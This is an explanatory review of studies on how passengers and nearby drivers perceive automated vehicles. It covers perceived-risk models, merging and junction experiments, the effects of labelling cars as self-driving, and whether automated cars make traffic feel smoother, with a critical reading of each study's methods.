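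Of the 2,341 people who started, the researchers excluded 177 who did not finish or who finished faster than the clips could play. The remaining 2,164 were 31 years old on average, mostly lived in Europe and all had a driving licence. The researchers also removed a person's ratings of an event if those ratings correlated at less than 0.3 with the group's average pattern, which left 141,628 ratings. Since 2,164 people rating 84 clips each would produce about 182,000, this step removed roughly 22 per cent. Many of the removed ratings probably came from people who weren't paying attention, but the step would also have removed ratings from anyone who really found a different moment frightening.

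Following distance affected the ratings much more than speed or braking did. When the car ahead braked, the effect size on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.32 for following distance, 0.02 for speed and 0.006 for the strength of braking. Braking could affect only the clips after it began, which partly explains the difference. Still, the gap was also the strongest predictor in the Delft merging regression.

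### Turning clip scores into a curve

A clip rated 7 could have felt dangerous for half a second or for all six seconds, so the researchers inferred how perceived risk changed during each event. An earlier version of the study, *Driver's perceived risk in relation to automated vehicle behaviour* (He, 2024), used interpolation, which means drawing a curve through the available ratings. The 2025 version puts stricter limits on the curve's shape.

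In the model, each important moment, such as a lane change or the start of braking, causes a response that rises quickly and fades slowly. Each response has the shape t^(a−1) × exp(−t ÷ b), where t is the time since that moment. The start times come from the video's script, and the values of a and b come from an earlier simulator experiment. A computer then adjusts a baseline and the height of each response until the curve's peak in every clip is close to the participant's rating.

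Suppose someone rates three clips 2, 7 and 4, and the car ahead brakes one second into the second clip. The inferred curve stays near 2 until the braking, climbs to 7, and then falls to about 4 by the start of the third clip. That is the curve's highest point in the third clip.

The researchers used these curves to compare clips with similar peaks in perceived risk. In one clip, the automated car followed another closely, and perceived risk both peaked at and averaged 5.41. In another, the car ahead braked, and perceived risk peaked at 5.11 but averaged only 2.78. Comparing only the peaks would miss that average perceived risk over the six seconds was nearly twice as high in the first clip.

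The same thing happened across types of event. Among clips rated about 4, the median time-averaged risk was 3.30 when a car moved over from the next lane and 1.97 when a car merged and braked. He et al. describe this as consistent with duration neglect, but they had asked participants to rate the most dangerous moment, so participants who ignored duration were following the instructions.

Part of the contrast also comes from the method. In the hard-braking events, the only scripted moment is the start of braking, so nothing makes the curve rise before then. A clip of steady close following therefore gets a flat line, and its average equals its peak. This is plausible because nothing in the scene changes, but it is still an assumption. A real passenger might get used to the short gap within a few seconds or become more and more anxious.

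### Does the curve match what people felt?

To check the method, the researchers returned to the Delft merging experiment and its 25 participants' continuous ratings from the steering-wheel button. They used some of the events to set the shape of the responses and kept nine others for the test. For each of the nine, they took only the highest value in each six-second segment and the values at the start and end, then tried to reconstruct the rest of the recording.

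The reconstructed curves were close to the recordings, with a typical error of 0.29 points out of 10 and an average rank correlation of 0.72. The correlation was statistically significant in eight of the nine events. About 92 per cent of the recorded values fell within the method's margin of uncertainty, close to the intended 95 per cent.

However, the recordings may not show when people felt at risk. For the PCAD paper, He and colleagues had examined continuous ratings from the same experiment and noticed that participants pressed the button in a fixed pattern, whatever the risk at that moment. They concluded that the ratings "do not offer reliable time-domain information" and didn't use them to test how PCAD's predictions changed over time. If people pressed in much the same way in every event, a shape learned from some events would fit the others well even if it had little to do with how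 much risk people felt. The test also covered only merging, so the curves for the other three types of event haven't been checked directly.

The researchers also recorded pupil size and heart rate, which could have provided independent evidence. Across the nine events, higher peaks in inferred risk tended to go with larger pupils (correlation 0.47) but lower heart rates (−0.35). Neither correlation was statistically significant.

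The researchers also compared the shapes of the curves, shifting each bodily signal by up to three seconds to find the best match. The median correlation was 0.79 for pupil size and 0.68 for heart rate. However, some agreement is expected when two curves each have one main peak and one can be shifted to fit the other. The match was better than chance in only four events for pupil size and three for heart rate.

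According to the median shifts, pupils responded 0.4 seconds before the inferred risk and heart rate responded 2.5 seconds after it. He and colleagues interpret this as a natural sequence, from rapid arousal to conscious feeling to a slower heart response. The individual events give little support for this sequence. In the three events where heart rate matched the inferred risk significantly, it changed at the same time as the risk in two and 1.1 seconds before it in the other. In three other events, the best shift was exactly three seconds, the longest allowed, so the true best match may lie outside that range or not exist.

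### Predicting the curve from the cars' motion

The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the inferred curves from 18 measurements, including distances, speeds, accelerations and required deceleration. The network received the current value of each and its average over five seconds. The researchers also fitted PCAD and the driving risk field to the same curves. They tested each model on events they had not used to fit it.

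| Model | Numbers adjusted to fit the data | Average error per event |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | about 1.04 million | 0.51 |
| PCAD | 7 | 1.62 |
| Driving risk field | 4, plus a scaling factor | 2.12 |

The network's advantage is large, and it isn't simply due to memorising the training events, because the test events were new. Many of them, though, differed from a training event in only one setting, such as 15 metres instead of 25. The network also did well in a harder test, where it had to predict a type of event missing from its training. Its median error was then between 0.42 and 0.55, compared with 0.45 when it trained on all four types.

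An error of 0.51 on an eleven-point scale is less impressive than it sounds, because perceived risk changed little during most of each event. In the merging events, for example, a model that always predicted 2.1 would have been within 0.18 of the inferred risk a third of the time. The correlation within each event is more informative, because a constant prediction can't follow rises and falls in risk. It averaged 0.81 for the network, which is strong.

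By this measure, the risk field followed the rise and fall of the curve better than PCAD in 90 of the 105 events, although its average error was larger. When the automated car itself merged, PCAD's correlation was negative in 13 of 27 events, meaning that its prediction tended to fall as the inferred risk rose.

The comparison was also harder for the formulas than for the network. The inferred curves fade slowly because the researchers gave them that shape, and the network could reproduce this using its five-second averages. PCAD and the risk field use only the current situation, so their predictions can drop as soon as the danger has passed. Their fitted constants were also unstable. For example, the risk field's look-ahead time ranged from 0.16 to 1.96 seconds, depending on which events the researchers used. At 100 km/h, a car travels about four metres in 0.16 seconds, which is less than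 any of the initial gaps. A more thorough search for good constants might have reduced the errors.

### What matters as risk rises and falls

A network with a million adjustable numbers is hard to interpret directly, so the researchers calculated Shapley values to find out which measurements mattered. These values divide each prediction among the inputs according to how much each one changes it. The researchers sorted the inputs into conflict cues and stability cues. Conflict cues, such as required deceleration, acceleration and relative speed, show how urgently the car must respond. Stability cues are distances and the vehicles' own speeds.

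At medium risk, conflict cues accounted for 43 per cent of the total when risk was steady and 58 per cent when it was rising. At high risk, the figures were 40 and 59 per cent. Stability cues typically had a share 10 percentage points higher when risk was falling than when it was rising within the same event. No single cue dominated at high risk, as the largest cue's share grew by only about one percentage point for each extra point of risk.

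This suggests that passengers first react to how quickly a situation is getting worse, and later look for enough distance to relax. If so, a car that brakes smoothly but then stays close to the vehicle ahead would leave its passengers uneasy for longer than necessary. But the shift could also come from the physics, because required deceleration is zero unless the gap is closing. It therefore contributes less once the danger has passed, even if people weigh every cue the same way throughout. He and colleagues say that the values describe how the network makes its predictions and are not direct evidence of what happens in the brain.

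A developer could use a network like this to find the moments in a simulated motorway drive that are most likely to worry people. Its absolute scores are less useful because the ratings came from people watching video clips, so the researchers emphasise comparisons within and between events. No one has shown that the network works in city traffic, where pedestrians, parked cars and junctions create different risks.

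The network also predicts the average of many people's curves, which can be far from what one passenger feels, as the Delft merging regression showed. The 2025 study does not report the network's error for individuals. The researchers also removed people whose ratings didn't follow the group's pattern, which excluded many of the passengers who would be hardest to predict.

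## How do drivers of nearby cars judge automated vehicles?

PCAD, the risk fields and the neural network all predict what someone inside the automated car will feel. A nearby driver in a conventional car doesn't feel the automated car brake and can't tell what its sensors have detected. This driver needs to know whether the automated car will give way, pull out or stop, but has to guess from outside, perhaps without knowing that software is in control.

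Human drivers can show their intentions with a wave or a glance, but people also infer intentions from how a car moves. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* cites research in which road users interpreted early slowing, creeping forward and stopping short as deliberate messages. An automated car makes the same movements, sometimes for reasons that nobody outside could guess. If it slows because its software has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, a driver waiting to merge may think it is giving way.

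In most experiments, nearby drivers judge one encounter with an automated vehicle at a time, though in a study of a roundabout in Milan they judged the traffic as a whole. Pedestrians also have to judge automated vehicles, but researchers treat their judgements as a separate viewpoint.

### Merging with an unknown partner

The same 2025 paper describes an experiment at Delft University of Technology in which 20 people wearing virtual-reality headsets drove in pairs. In each pair, one person drove on a single-lane main road and the other on a ramp joining it. To control how the cars met, the researchers used cruise control to hold both at set speeds until the merging lane began, when the drivers took over.

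Each person completed 40 trials, half against the other participant and half against an automated car. The researchers told both participants they would meet only each other. This kept opinions about automation out of the ratings, so any difference had to come from how the cars drove.

The automated car used an interaction-aware controller, which predicts how a human driver will respond to each manoeuvre the car could make and picks the one with the best expected result. Researchers usually test such controllers on simulated drivers, but the original developers had tried this one with eight people, who saw the road from above.

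Participants collided with each other in 3 of 200 meetings (1.5 per cent) and with the automated car in 11 of 400 (about 2.8 per cent). There were half as many meetings between participants because each one counted as a trial for both drivers. The difference in collision rates was not statistically significant, but collisions were too rare to show whether the true rates differ. The researchers would have needed about 2,000 meetings of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size.

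The car on the main road usually stayed in front. Who was driving the other car significantly affected the order only for participants on the ramp (p = 0.024), not for those on the main road, and the difference was slight. The automated car would have seemed about as good at merging as a person if judged only by collisions and merge order.

The participants reacted less favourably. In both positions, they looked at the automated car for significantly longer than at the human-driven one. The researchers interpret this as extra mental work, since a driver who can't tell what another car will do has to keep checking it. But they measured total looking time until the merging car crossed the lane marking, so a merge that took longer would also have raised the total.

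Participants used two steering-wheel buttons to report how safe they felt. At the moment the merging car crossed the marking, they reported feeling safe less often, and unsafe more often, when the other car was automated. The paper gives no statistical test of this difference, so it is weaker evidence than the looking times. The researchers excluded the collision trials from this analysis to study typical merges. Most of the excluded trials involved the automated car, so the exclusion probably made it look slightly safer than participants had found it.

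The cars had different colours, which the researchers did not explain. Afterwards, 13 of the 20 participants said that cars of different colours had behaved differently. One wrote that the green car, which was automated, "didn't know what he wanted to do". Others described abrupt speed changes or reckless driving. The question mentioned colour, which may have prompted some of these answers. Participants could also have been thinking of the collisions.

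Of the 13, five said they responded by taking the initiative, for example by speeding up to merge first. Seven became more cautious, and one of them explained that a larger distance felt safer.

Familiarity may explain part of the result, because participants had practised ten merges with each other before the trials and none with the automated car. The researchers had also retuned the controller and changed its model of how a car moves. The experiment is therefore good evidence that drivers found this version of one controller hard to interpret, but it provides little evidence about automated cars in general.

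### A framework with four parts

The experiment was a first trial of an evaluation framework based on research into how people interact with robots. The framework has four domains:

- Interaction effect is how the encounter leaves the driver feeling, including trust and perceived safety.
- Interaction perception is how the driver understands the car, such as whether its next move is easy to predict and whether it follows social rules.
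- Interaction effort is the work the driver has to do. Smoothness belongs here because an erratic path is harder to anticipate.
- Interaction ability is how well the automated car itself performs.

The researchers chose one measure for each domain: button ratings, the questionnaire, looking time, and collisions and merge order. The framework is useful because it reveals problems that a count of successful merges would miss. But it doesn't specify how to weight the domains, so researchers can't use it to choose between a car that merges more reliably and one that drivers find easier to predict.

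### Who crosses first?

An earlier experiment, *Evaluation of automated vehicle behavior in intersection scenarios* (Streubel, de Beaucorps and Nashashibi, 2017), also concealed that the other car was automated, but varied how boldly it drove. Sixteen people each drove straight across a simulated junction 36 times, always with priority. The automated car could go first only if it predicted a long enough post-encroachment time, the time between one car leaving the shared part of the junction and the other entering it. The minimum was 1.5 seconds in the passive setting and 0.5 seconds in the aggressive one.

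The automated car went first in 49 per cent of crossings on its aggressive setting and 33 per cent on its passive setting. Participants rated the car as riskier and less natural on the aggressive setting. They also gave higher risk ratings when it went first, whichever setting it used.

When the automated vehicle crossed first, participants tended to rate crossings with longer gaps as less risky. The correlation between the risk rating and the actual post-encroachment time (the time between one vehicle leaving the shared space and the other entering it) was −0.42, so the gap explained only about 18 per cent of the variation in ratings. Some of the remaining variation may be noise, because the researchers suspected that a few participants had misunderstood the risk scale.

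Signals probably matter too. The manoeuvre with the lowest naturalness score was a left turn across the participant's path by an oncoming car. Streubel and colleagues attribute the low score to the simulated cars' lack of indicators, which meant participants couldn't know that the car was about to turn. They would have had the same problem with a human driver.

### Does the word "autonomous" make a car feel less safe?

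Other researchers have instead kept the driving the same and changed only what participants believe about it. In *A Simulator Study on Car User's Perceptions in Interaction with Autonomous Shuttles*, Meda, Ilic and colleagues (2025) had people drive a 1.6-kilometre route through a simulated university campus near Munich, sharing the road with a shuttle bus. Before the second drive, the researchers told them that the shuttle was now autonomous, but changed nothing else.

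The 22 people in the analysis rated their safety at 5.9 out of 7 with the conventional shuttle and 2.8 with the supposedly autonomous one. This is a very large effect for one spoken sentence, and there are reasons to doubt it. The "autonomous" drive always came second, so the order could have affected the ratings. The researchers also announced the change just before asking about safety, which hinted at what they expected to find. Stress barely changed, at 2.7 and 2.8, which is odd if people felt so much less safe.

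The published figures may also contain a mistake. The autonomous shuttle's safety and stress ratings have the same mean (2.818) and standard deviation (1.816). Two different questions seldom produce results that match to three decimal places, so one set of figures may be a copy of the other. The statistical test shows a large difference in safety (p < 0.001), but it would also do so if the error was already in the data. Until someone repeats the experiment, its result is weak evidence that the label alone makes drivers feel unsafe.

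### Pulling out in front of automated cars

A larger experiment, reported in TRL's *Driver responses to encountering automated vehicles in an urban environment* (2017), found no such effect. The experiment was part of GATEway, a British project to test automated transport in Greenwich, London. Sixty drivers read that automated cars avoid risks and obey traffic laws, then met such cars in a simulator. The automated cars drove exactly like the human-driven ones but had a laser sensor on the roof, which was more conspicuous on some cars than on others.

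In one task, participants had to cross a stream of 20 cars travelling at 20 miles per hour. The gaps between the cars grew from 0.5 to 6.5 seconds. The penetration rate, or the share of cars that were automated, was either 20 or 80 per cent.

Participants accepted an average gap of 4.62 seconds when a smaller share of the cars were automated and 4.42 seconds when a larger share were (p = 0.04). At the speed of the traffic, the difference is less than two metres. Participants did not accept significantly smaller gaps in front of automated cars than in front of human-driven ones, and making the sensors more or less conspicuous made no difference. If they trusted the automation, they seem to have applied that trust to all the traffic.

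In the other task, participants had to overtake a slow car while another approached in the overtaking lane. They could pull out in front of the approaching car or let it pass.

| Approaching car | Drives | Participant pulled out in front |
|---|---|---|
| Human-driven | 120 | 9 (7.5%) |
| Automated, less conspicuous sensor | 120 | 15 (12.5%) |
| Automated, more conspicuous sensor | 120 | 21 (17.5%) |

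The numbers rise as the automation becomes easier to recognise, which is what one would expect if drivers were taking advantage of it. However, four drivers made nearly half of these manoeuvres, and TRL considered the numbers too small for a reliable test. Only one of the four said the type of car had affected his decision. He thought the automated cars "dropped back when you pull out", although the human-driven ones did the same.

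Ratings of safety, comfort, frustration and difficulty did not depend significantly on the type of car in either task. In the interviews and written comments, most participants said they had looked at the size of the gap rather than who was driving. A few had used the label, including one woman who had been "actively looking for self-driving vehicles" because she felt able to pull out into a smaller gap in front of them. A man of 63 expected that owning an automated car would be frustrating because other drivers would constantly cut in front of it.

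### The same test on a real road

In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) tested 18 men in their own cars on a quiet Dutch road. The same professional driver always drove the other vehicle, a Toyota Prius. In some runs the Prius carried a fake laser sensor and a "Self-driving" sticker, and its driver held the bottom of the steering wheel to make his hands less visible.

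As the Prius approached at 40 km/h, participants lowered a hand at the last moment they would still have pulled out in front of it. This measured the shortest gap they would accept, called the critical gap, which was significantly smaller when the Prius appeared to be automated (p = 0.001).

Before the last three "self-driving" runs, half the participants read that the car could fully detect its surroundings and drove very safely. Their average critical gap fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds, or from about 98 to 84 metres. The others read that the car sometimes failed to detect its surroundings, and their average hardly changed (from 6.7 to 6.5 seconds). The two groups did not differ significantly when compared directly, so the evidence that the information caused the change is modest. The warning may have had little effect because participants could see a person in the driver's seat and assumed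 he would intervene.

Participants who had read the positive description also moved back in sooner after overtaking, leaving 1.3 seconds instead of 1.7. But the label didn't significantly affect how closely they followed the Prius or how much room they left beside it.

Soni and colleagues attribute this pattern to which car has to react. A driver who pulls out or cuts in ahead of another car relies on it to slow down if necessary, whereas a driver who follows it controls the gap and gains nothing from its quick reactions. This explanation fits the results well, although the satellite positioning used to measure following distance was accurate only to about four metres and could have missed a small change.

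Participants rated their trust in the "self-driving" and ordinary Prius almost the same (p = 0.98), even though their critical gaps differed. Asking only about trust would therefore have missed the change in their behaviour. This may be because a general question about trust doesn't capture a specific belief, such as that the car will brake in time. However, participants gave a hand signal instead of pulling out, and people may be bolder when signalling than when driving their own car.

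### When drivers know the car's style

In those two experiments, participants had been told that automated cars were cautious, or had little reason to think otherwise. By contrast, in *How do the recognizability and driving styles of automated vehicles affect human drivers* (Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, 2022), 95 participants pulled out at simulated junctions into traffic that included aggressive or defensive automated cars. They could recognise these cars in some drives but not in others.

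When the aggressive automated cars were recognisable, participants accepted significantly larger gaps in front of them than in front of recognisable defensive ones. They made no such distinction in front of human-driven cars in the same traffic. When the automated cars were not recognisable, critical gaps were smaller in aggressive traffic than in defensive traffic. Perhaps participants who could not recognise the automated cars matched the style of the traffic around them.

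Drivers who recognise an automated car can therefore leave a larger or smaller gap, depending on what they have learned about such cars. Prior beliefs have a similar effect. Soni and colleagues describe a test-track experiment in China in which people who believed in automated cars followed them more closely than human-driven ones, sceptics kept further back, and people with neutral views made no distinction. The experiment had only ten participants, but it shows how an average can hide opposite reactions.

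In a Swedish simulator study, *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles* (2022), more than 90 per cent of participants drove significantly differently among automated vehicles, but here too, the changes were not all in the same direction.

### Sharing streets with robotaxis

Drivers in several American cities now meet automated taxis on ordinary trips, so their opinions could show whether the simulator results hold on real streets. Most of these drivers know the cars only from outside. In Batur and Pendyala's survey of 8,567 US adults in February and March 2026, about one in fourteen had ridden in an automated vehicle.

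*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that 5 per cent of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents had recently used a robotaxi, and that most residents doubted the cars' safety. Ardary (2026) reports in *Poll* that Texans support self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards.

These doubts contrast with the crash record. Streetsblog SF (2026) reports an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent. Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. Their overall crash rate was 71 per cent lower than human drivers' in Los Angeles but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, possibly because the police are inconsistent about which crashes they record. How often other drivers run into the back of a Waymo would be better evidence of whether its braking surprises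 them.

People may become more comfortable with robotaxis when the cars operate where they live. In a 2026 survey described by InsideEVs, about 30 per cent of parents in areas served by Waymo would let their children ride in a robotaxi, compared with 12 per cent of those in cities without the service. But the cities may have differed before the cars arrived. Willingness to ride also doesn't show how drivers judge the robotaxis they meet at junctions, since someone who would never ride in one might still think it drives considerately.

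Video recordings give more direct evidence. The Delft paper on merging cites a 2023 analysis by Brown and colleagues, who used publicly available videos to study how human drivers reacted to a real automated car. Such recordings show confusion and courtesy in real traffic, but not how common either is or how safe the drivers felt.

### Hard to read, or easy to exploit?

This research can be read as showing either that nearby drivers find automated cars hard to predict and feel less safe around them, or that they trust the cars' caution and take advantage of it. The two readings are compatible because the experiments behind them changed different things. The paired merging experiment changed how the car drove, while participants thought a human was driving it. In the GATEway trial and on the Dutch road, the change was in what participants believed. They thought the car was automated, although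 it drove like any other car.

The evidence on perceived safety better supports the first reading. Participants in the merging experiment noticed something wrong without any label, and their looking times and comments suggest that they couldn't tell what the car would do. Neither GATEway nor the Dutch experiment found that the label alone made drivers feel safer or more trusting.

The evidence on behaviour favours the second reading, especially where the automated car has to react. The Dutch critical gaps are the clearest evidence. Soni and colleagues also cite a German simulator study in which people in a hurry were more likely to pull out in front of an automated car than a human-driven one. Being in a hurry gives drivers a reason to use an advantage they might otherwise ignore. Several GATEway participants said they would pull out in front of an automated car if they were short of time.

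Still, a driver who leaves a short gap doesn't necessarily trust the car behind. One participant in the merging experiment overtook the automated cars to get away from their unpredictable speed changes, but to an observer this would have looked like confidence, or even bullying. Researchers can't tell these motives apart if they record only gaps, and they could miss the change in behaviour if they collect only ratings.

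Making automated cars easier to predict might also make them easier to exploit. Some GATEway participants said they could pull out more sharply in front of an automated car because it keeps a steadier speed.

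## Does traffic feel smoother with more automated vehicles in it?

An automated car's steady speed, which lets other drivers pull out in front of it, could also give the drivers behind it less reason to brake. Researchers have tested with real cars whether this makes traffic flow more evenly. There is much less evidence on whether drivers notice. The most direct attempt to ask them is a ten-person simulator study of a roundabout in Milan.

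### How engineers measure smooth traffic

The simplest measure of smoothness is how much speeds vary. Suppose one car holds 5 m/s while another spends half its time at 10 m/s and half standing still. Both average 5 m/s, but the standard deviation of speed is 0 for the steady car and 5 m/s for the other. Some researchers instead report the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation and makes the same improvement look larger. For example, halving the standard deviation cuts the variance by three-quarters.

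Speed variation doesn't show whether cars slowed gently or abruptly, so researchers also count how often cars stop or brake hard. They also check whether a disturbance grows or fades as it passes along a line of cars. Engineers call the line "string stable" if the disturbance fades. Suppose a driver slows by 2 m/s. The tenth driver behind slows by 5.2 m/s if each driver slows by 10 per cent more than the one ahead, but by only 0.7 m/s if each slows by 10 per cent less.

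A disturbance that grows can become a stop-and-go wave, a band of slow traffic that moves backwards along the road as cars join it at the rear and leave it at the front. *A Review of Stop-and-Go Traffic Wave Suppression Strategies* (2025) reports that these waves travel at 10 to 20 km/h, some for as far as 50 kilometres. A wave moving at 15 km/h takes more than three hours to cover that distance, so drivers may have to brake because of a disturbance that began long before they set out.

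### One steady car on a circular track

In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tested whether a single car could remove stop-and-go waves. They put 21 or 22 cars on a circular track 260 metres long and told the drivers to catch up whenever a gap opened. Waves formed in every experiment, although the track had no junctions or obstacles.

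One car then began to drive at close to the average speed of the traffic. When the car ahead sped up, it let a gap open, and when the car ahead slowed down, it used up the gap instead of braking. In experiment A, software controlled the car's speed, but the researchers chose the target speed. In experiment B, a trained person drove in the same way without automation. In experiment C, the software also worked out the target speed.

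| Experiment | Standard deviation of speed | Hard braking, per car per km | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: software, speed set by researchers | 3.31 → 0.64 m/s | 8.58 → 0.12 | +14.1% |
| B: trained human driver | 2.36 → 1.19 m/s | 9.50 → 2.27 | +9.8% |
| C: software, speed set by itself | 3.85 → 1.74 m/s | 9.66 → 2.47 | −2.5% |

Traffic became much smoother each time, and the wave came back in experiments A and B when the car returned to ordinary driving. This is strong evidence that one car in about twenty can smooth the traffic around it. Experiment B also shows that driving style matters more than automation, because a human driver using a speedometer halved the speed variation.

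The exact figures overstate the improvement, because the table compares each wave with the best period that followed. In experiment A, that was the first period with a target of 7.5 m/s. When the researchers raised the target to 8 m/s, the car caught up with the traffic ahead and a wave formed again. When they returned to 7.5 m/s, the standard deviation fell only to 1.14 m/s. The increase in cars per hour is also hard to attribute to the software, since the highest flow in experiment A came after the researchers had switched it off.

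### On a motorway

A steady car can smooth traffic more easily on a circular track, because every other driver is both behind it and ahead of it. On an open road, its influence has to travel backwards through drivers who may start new waves. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports an open-road test during the morning rush hour on a four-lane stretch of Interstate 24 near Nashville. The test car, a Toyota RAV4, ran software that aimed for the speed the traffic would have without the wave, and 276 roadside cameras tracked the surrounding vehicles.

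As one wave passed, the variance of speed was 19.6 m²/s² among the vehicles ahead of the Toyota and 52 per cent lower, at 9.4, among those up to 400 metres behind it. The standard deviation fell from 4.4 to 3.1 m/s, or 31 per cent, compared with 81 per cent in the best track experiment. The benefit faded with distance. Over the first kilometre behind the Toyota, the variance was 22 per cent lower than ahead of it, but over the first 1.4 kilometres it was 5 per cent higher.

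The result comes from one car and one wave, so some of the difference could be chance. But Hayat and colleagues compared the Toyota's lane with one two lanes over, where the wave continued, which makes it more likely that the Toyota caused the change.

The Toyota was one of 100 automated cars that joined the traffic that week. Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES*, a summary of the project, reports that automated cars can smooth traffic waves when they make up about 5 per cent of traffic. Hayat and colleagues had expected them to make up only 1 to 3 per cent of traffic on this road.

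All these cars had software designed to damp waves, but ordinary driver assistance may amplify them. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, recorded how a 2015 luxury electric car using adaptive cruise control followed another vehicle. They fitted a model to the car's behaviour at the shortest and longest following distances. The model was string unstable at both, meaning that a line of such cars would damp some disturbances but amplify others. More automated vehicles therefore don't guarantee smoother traffic, even by physical measures.

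### Would drivers notice?

Damping a wave can also annoy the driver behind. Suppose the car ahead of an automated car spends 20 seconds at 10 m/s, then 20 seconds at 2 m/s, and repeats this. If the automated car holds the average speed of 6 m/s, the gap in front of it grows by 80 metres and then closes again. The driver behind it hardly has to brake, but spends 20 seconds watching the gap widen while the automated car stays at the same speed. On a road with several lanes, other drivers may move into the gap.

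The track and motorway researchers didn't measure drivers' opinions, so the trials don't show whether people enjoyed the steadier flow or felt held up. Other researchers have studied what drivers think of traffic, but mostly in traffic without automated vehicles.

Traffic engineers in the United States grade motorways by "level of service", which the official manual bases on density, the number of vehicles per kilometre or mile of lane. Choocharukul, in *An analysis of traveler perceptions of freeway traffic quality*, argues that the manual doesn't adequately address how travellers perceive a road's quality. Guensler, Ko and Hunter, in *Variability in Traffic Flow Quality Experienced by Drivers*, add that density doesn't capture differences between individual drivers' experiences, which may depend on their lane or their place in a line of cars. In Nashville, for example, a driver 200 metres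 behind the Toyota had a different drive from one a kilometre behind it, although both were in the same congestion.

In the Danish study *Car Drivers' Experienced Level of Service on Freeways*, people rated their satisfaction with video clips of motorways on six levels, giving 7,497 usable ratings. The predictors of satisfaction included average speed, the speed limit, the number of entries and exits, the flow of long vehicles, the width of the hard shoulder and the direction of the sunlight, but not speed variation.

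Drivers may still care about stop-and-go traffic. People watching clips don't feel the motion, and average speed may already reflect much of the congestion. *Car Drivers Experienced Level of Service on Rural Roads and Urban Streets* (2023), from the same research group, lists speed variation among the influences found in earlier motorway studies. But the results suggest that smoothness is only a small part of how people rate traffic, and automated cars can't change some other influences, such as the sun. To learn whether drivers notice smoother traffic, researchers have to ask about smoothness specifically.

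### The Milan roundabout

In *Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles Interacting in a Roundabout*, Ferrarotti, Luca and colleagues (2023) asked how smooth the traffic felt as a whole, rather than in single encounters, at two penetration rates of automated vehicles. They knew of no earlier study that had done so.

They modelled a real four-way roundabout in SUMO, a widely used program that simulates each vehicle separately. They measured queues and flows at the roundabout for an hour, then adjusted the simulated drivers until the queues matched. They then removed the pedestrian crossings and restricted lanes, so the final simulation contained only cars, at 1,540 per hour.

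The automated cars shared one driving policy, trained through reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries many actions and gradually favours those that earn the most reward. The policy used the position and acceleration of each car and its nearest neighbours in front, behind, left and right to choose that car's next acceleration and decide whether to change lane.

The reward had two parts, one for speed and one for pollution. The speed part works like this:

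speed reward = largest allowed deviation − actual deviation from the desired speed (never below 0)

If the desired speed were 8 m/s and the largest allowed deviation were also 8 m/s, a car would earn 8 points at the desired speed, 5 points at 5 m/s and nothing while standing still. A crash ends the simulation early, so the policy earns no points after it. The pollution part works the same way, with a target level of emissions in place of the desired speed.

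This reward encourages steady driving because stopping and accelerating lower the score. But it doesn't account for how much room the car leaves other drivers or how safe they feel. If people felt safer around these cars, that would be a side effect of the cars' training.

### Half a second faster

Before involving any participants, Ferrarotti and colleagues simulated an hour of traffic at each share of automated vehicles from 0 to 100 per cent, in steps of ten. The "human-driven" cars followed a standard formula for driver behaviour. The table shows average crossing times for four of these shares. The last column is calculated from the number of cars of each kind.

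| Share of automated cars | Human-driven cars | Automated cars | All cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.94 s | – | 17.94 s |
| 20% | 17.17 s | 17.02 s | 17.14 s |
| 80% | 16.63 s | 15.98 s | 16.11 s |
| 100% | – | 15.31 s | 15.31 s |

Human-driven cars saved time too, although the way they drove had not changed. Raising the share of automated cars from zero to 20 per cent saved them 0.77 seconds, and raising it further to 80 per cent saved only another 0.54 seconds.

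Crossing time is an indirect measure of smoothness, since a car can cross quickly by accelerating and braking hard. Fuel consumption is a more direct measure, because stop-and-go driving wastes fuel. The consumption score of the human-driven cars fell from 0.64 at 20 per cent automation to 0.49 at 80 per cent. However, the researchers scored each car relative to the best and worst cars in the same simulation. If every car had used half as much fuel, the scores would have been the same, so a lower score doesn't show how much fuel the traffic saved, or whether it saved any.

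### Driving in the simulated traffic

Participants sat in a moving cockpit at the Polytechnic University of Milan, in front of a 270-degree screen. The cockpit can slide more than four metres and tilt, so drivers feel braking and turning. *Traffic simulation with human in the loop* (Previati, Mastinu and colleagues, 2023), which reports an earlier test with the same equipment, describes how the driving simulator works with SUMO. Every 5 milliseconds, the simulator sends SUMO the position of the participant's car. SUMO then moves all the other cars and sends back their positions, so that the screen can show them. The other cars can react to the participant, and the delay is too short for a person to notice.

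SUMO's cars follow unnaturally simple paths, so in that earlier test the team slightly altered the paths to look smooth before displaying them. The change makes the scene more believable, but it may hide some of the unevenness that participants were supposed to judge.

For the later study, Ferrarotti and colleagues recruited five women and five men aged 22 to 33 who had never used a driving simulator. After practising for about ten minutes on a simulated motorway, the participants drove in roundabout traffic twice, once with 20 per cent automated cars and once with 80 per cent. They then answered three questions comparing the rides, choosing either ride "definitely" or "partially", or answering that there was no difference.

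| | Definitely 80% | Partially 80% | Undecided | Partially 20% | Definitely 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoother traffic | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Safer traffic | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Preferred overall | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

### Could the answers be chance?

The researchers did not test the answers statistically, but a sign test is easy to do by hand. It gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if each person were equally likely to choose either ride.

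Ten coins can land in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely ways. In 112 of them, at least eight coins land the same way up, so the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one for safety is 112 ÷ 1,024, or 0.11. For overall preference, 352 of the 1,024 outcomes are at least as uneven as seven to three, so p = 0.34. For smoothness, leaving out the undecided participant gives five to four, the most even split possible among nine people, so p = 1.0.

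The answers about smoothness therefore provide no evidence that traffic felt smoother with more automated cars. They don't show that it felt the same either, because ten people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. If one person had answered the other way, the majority would have reversed.

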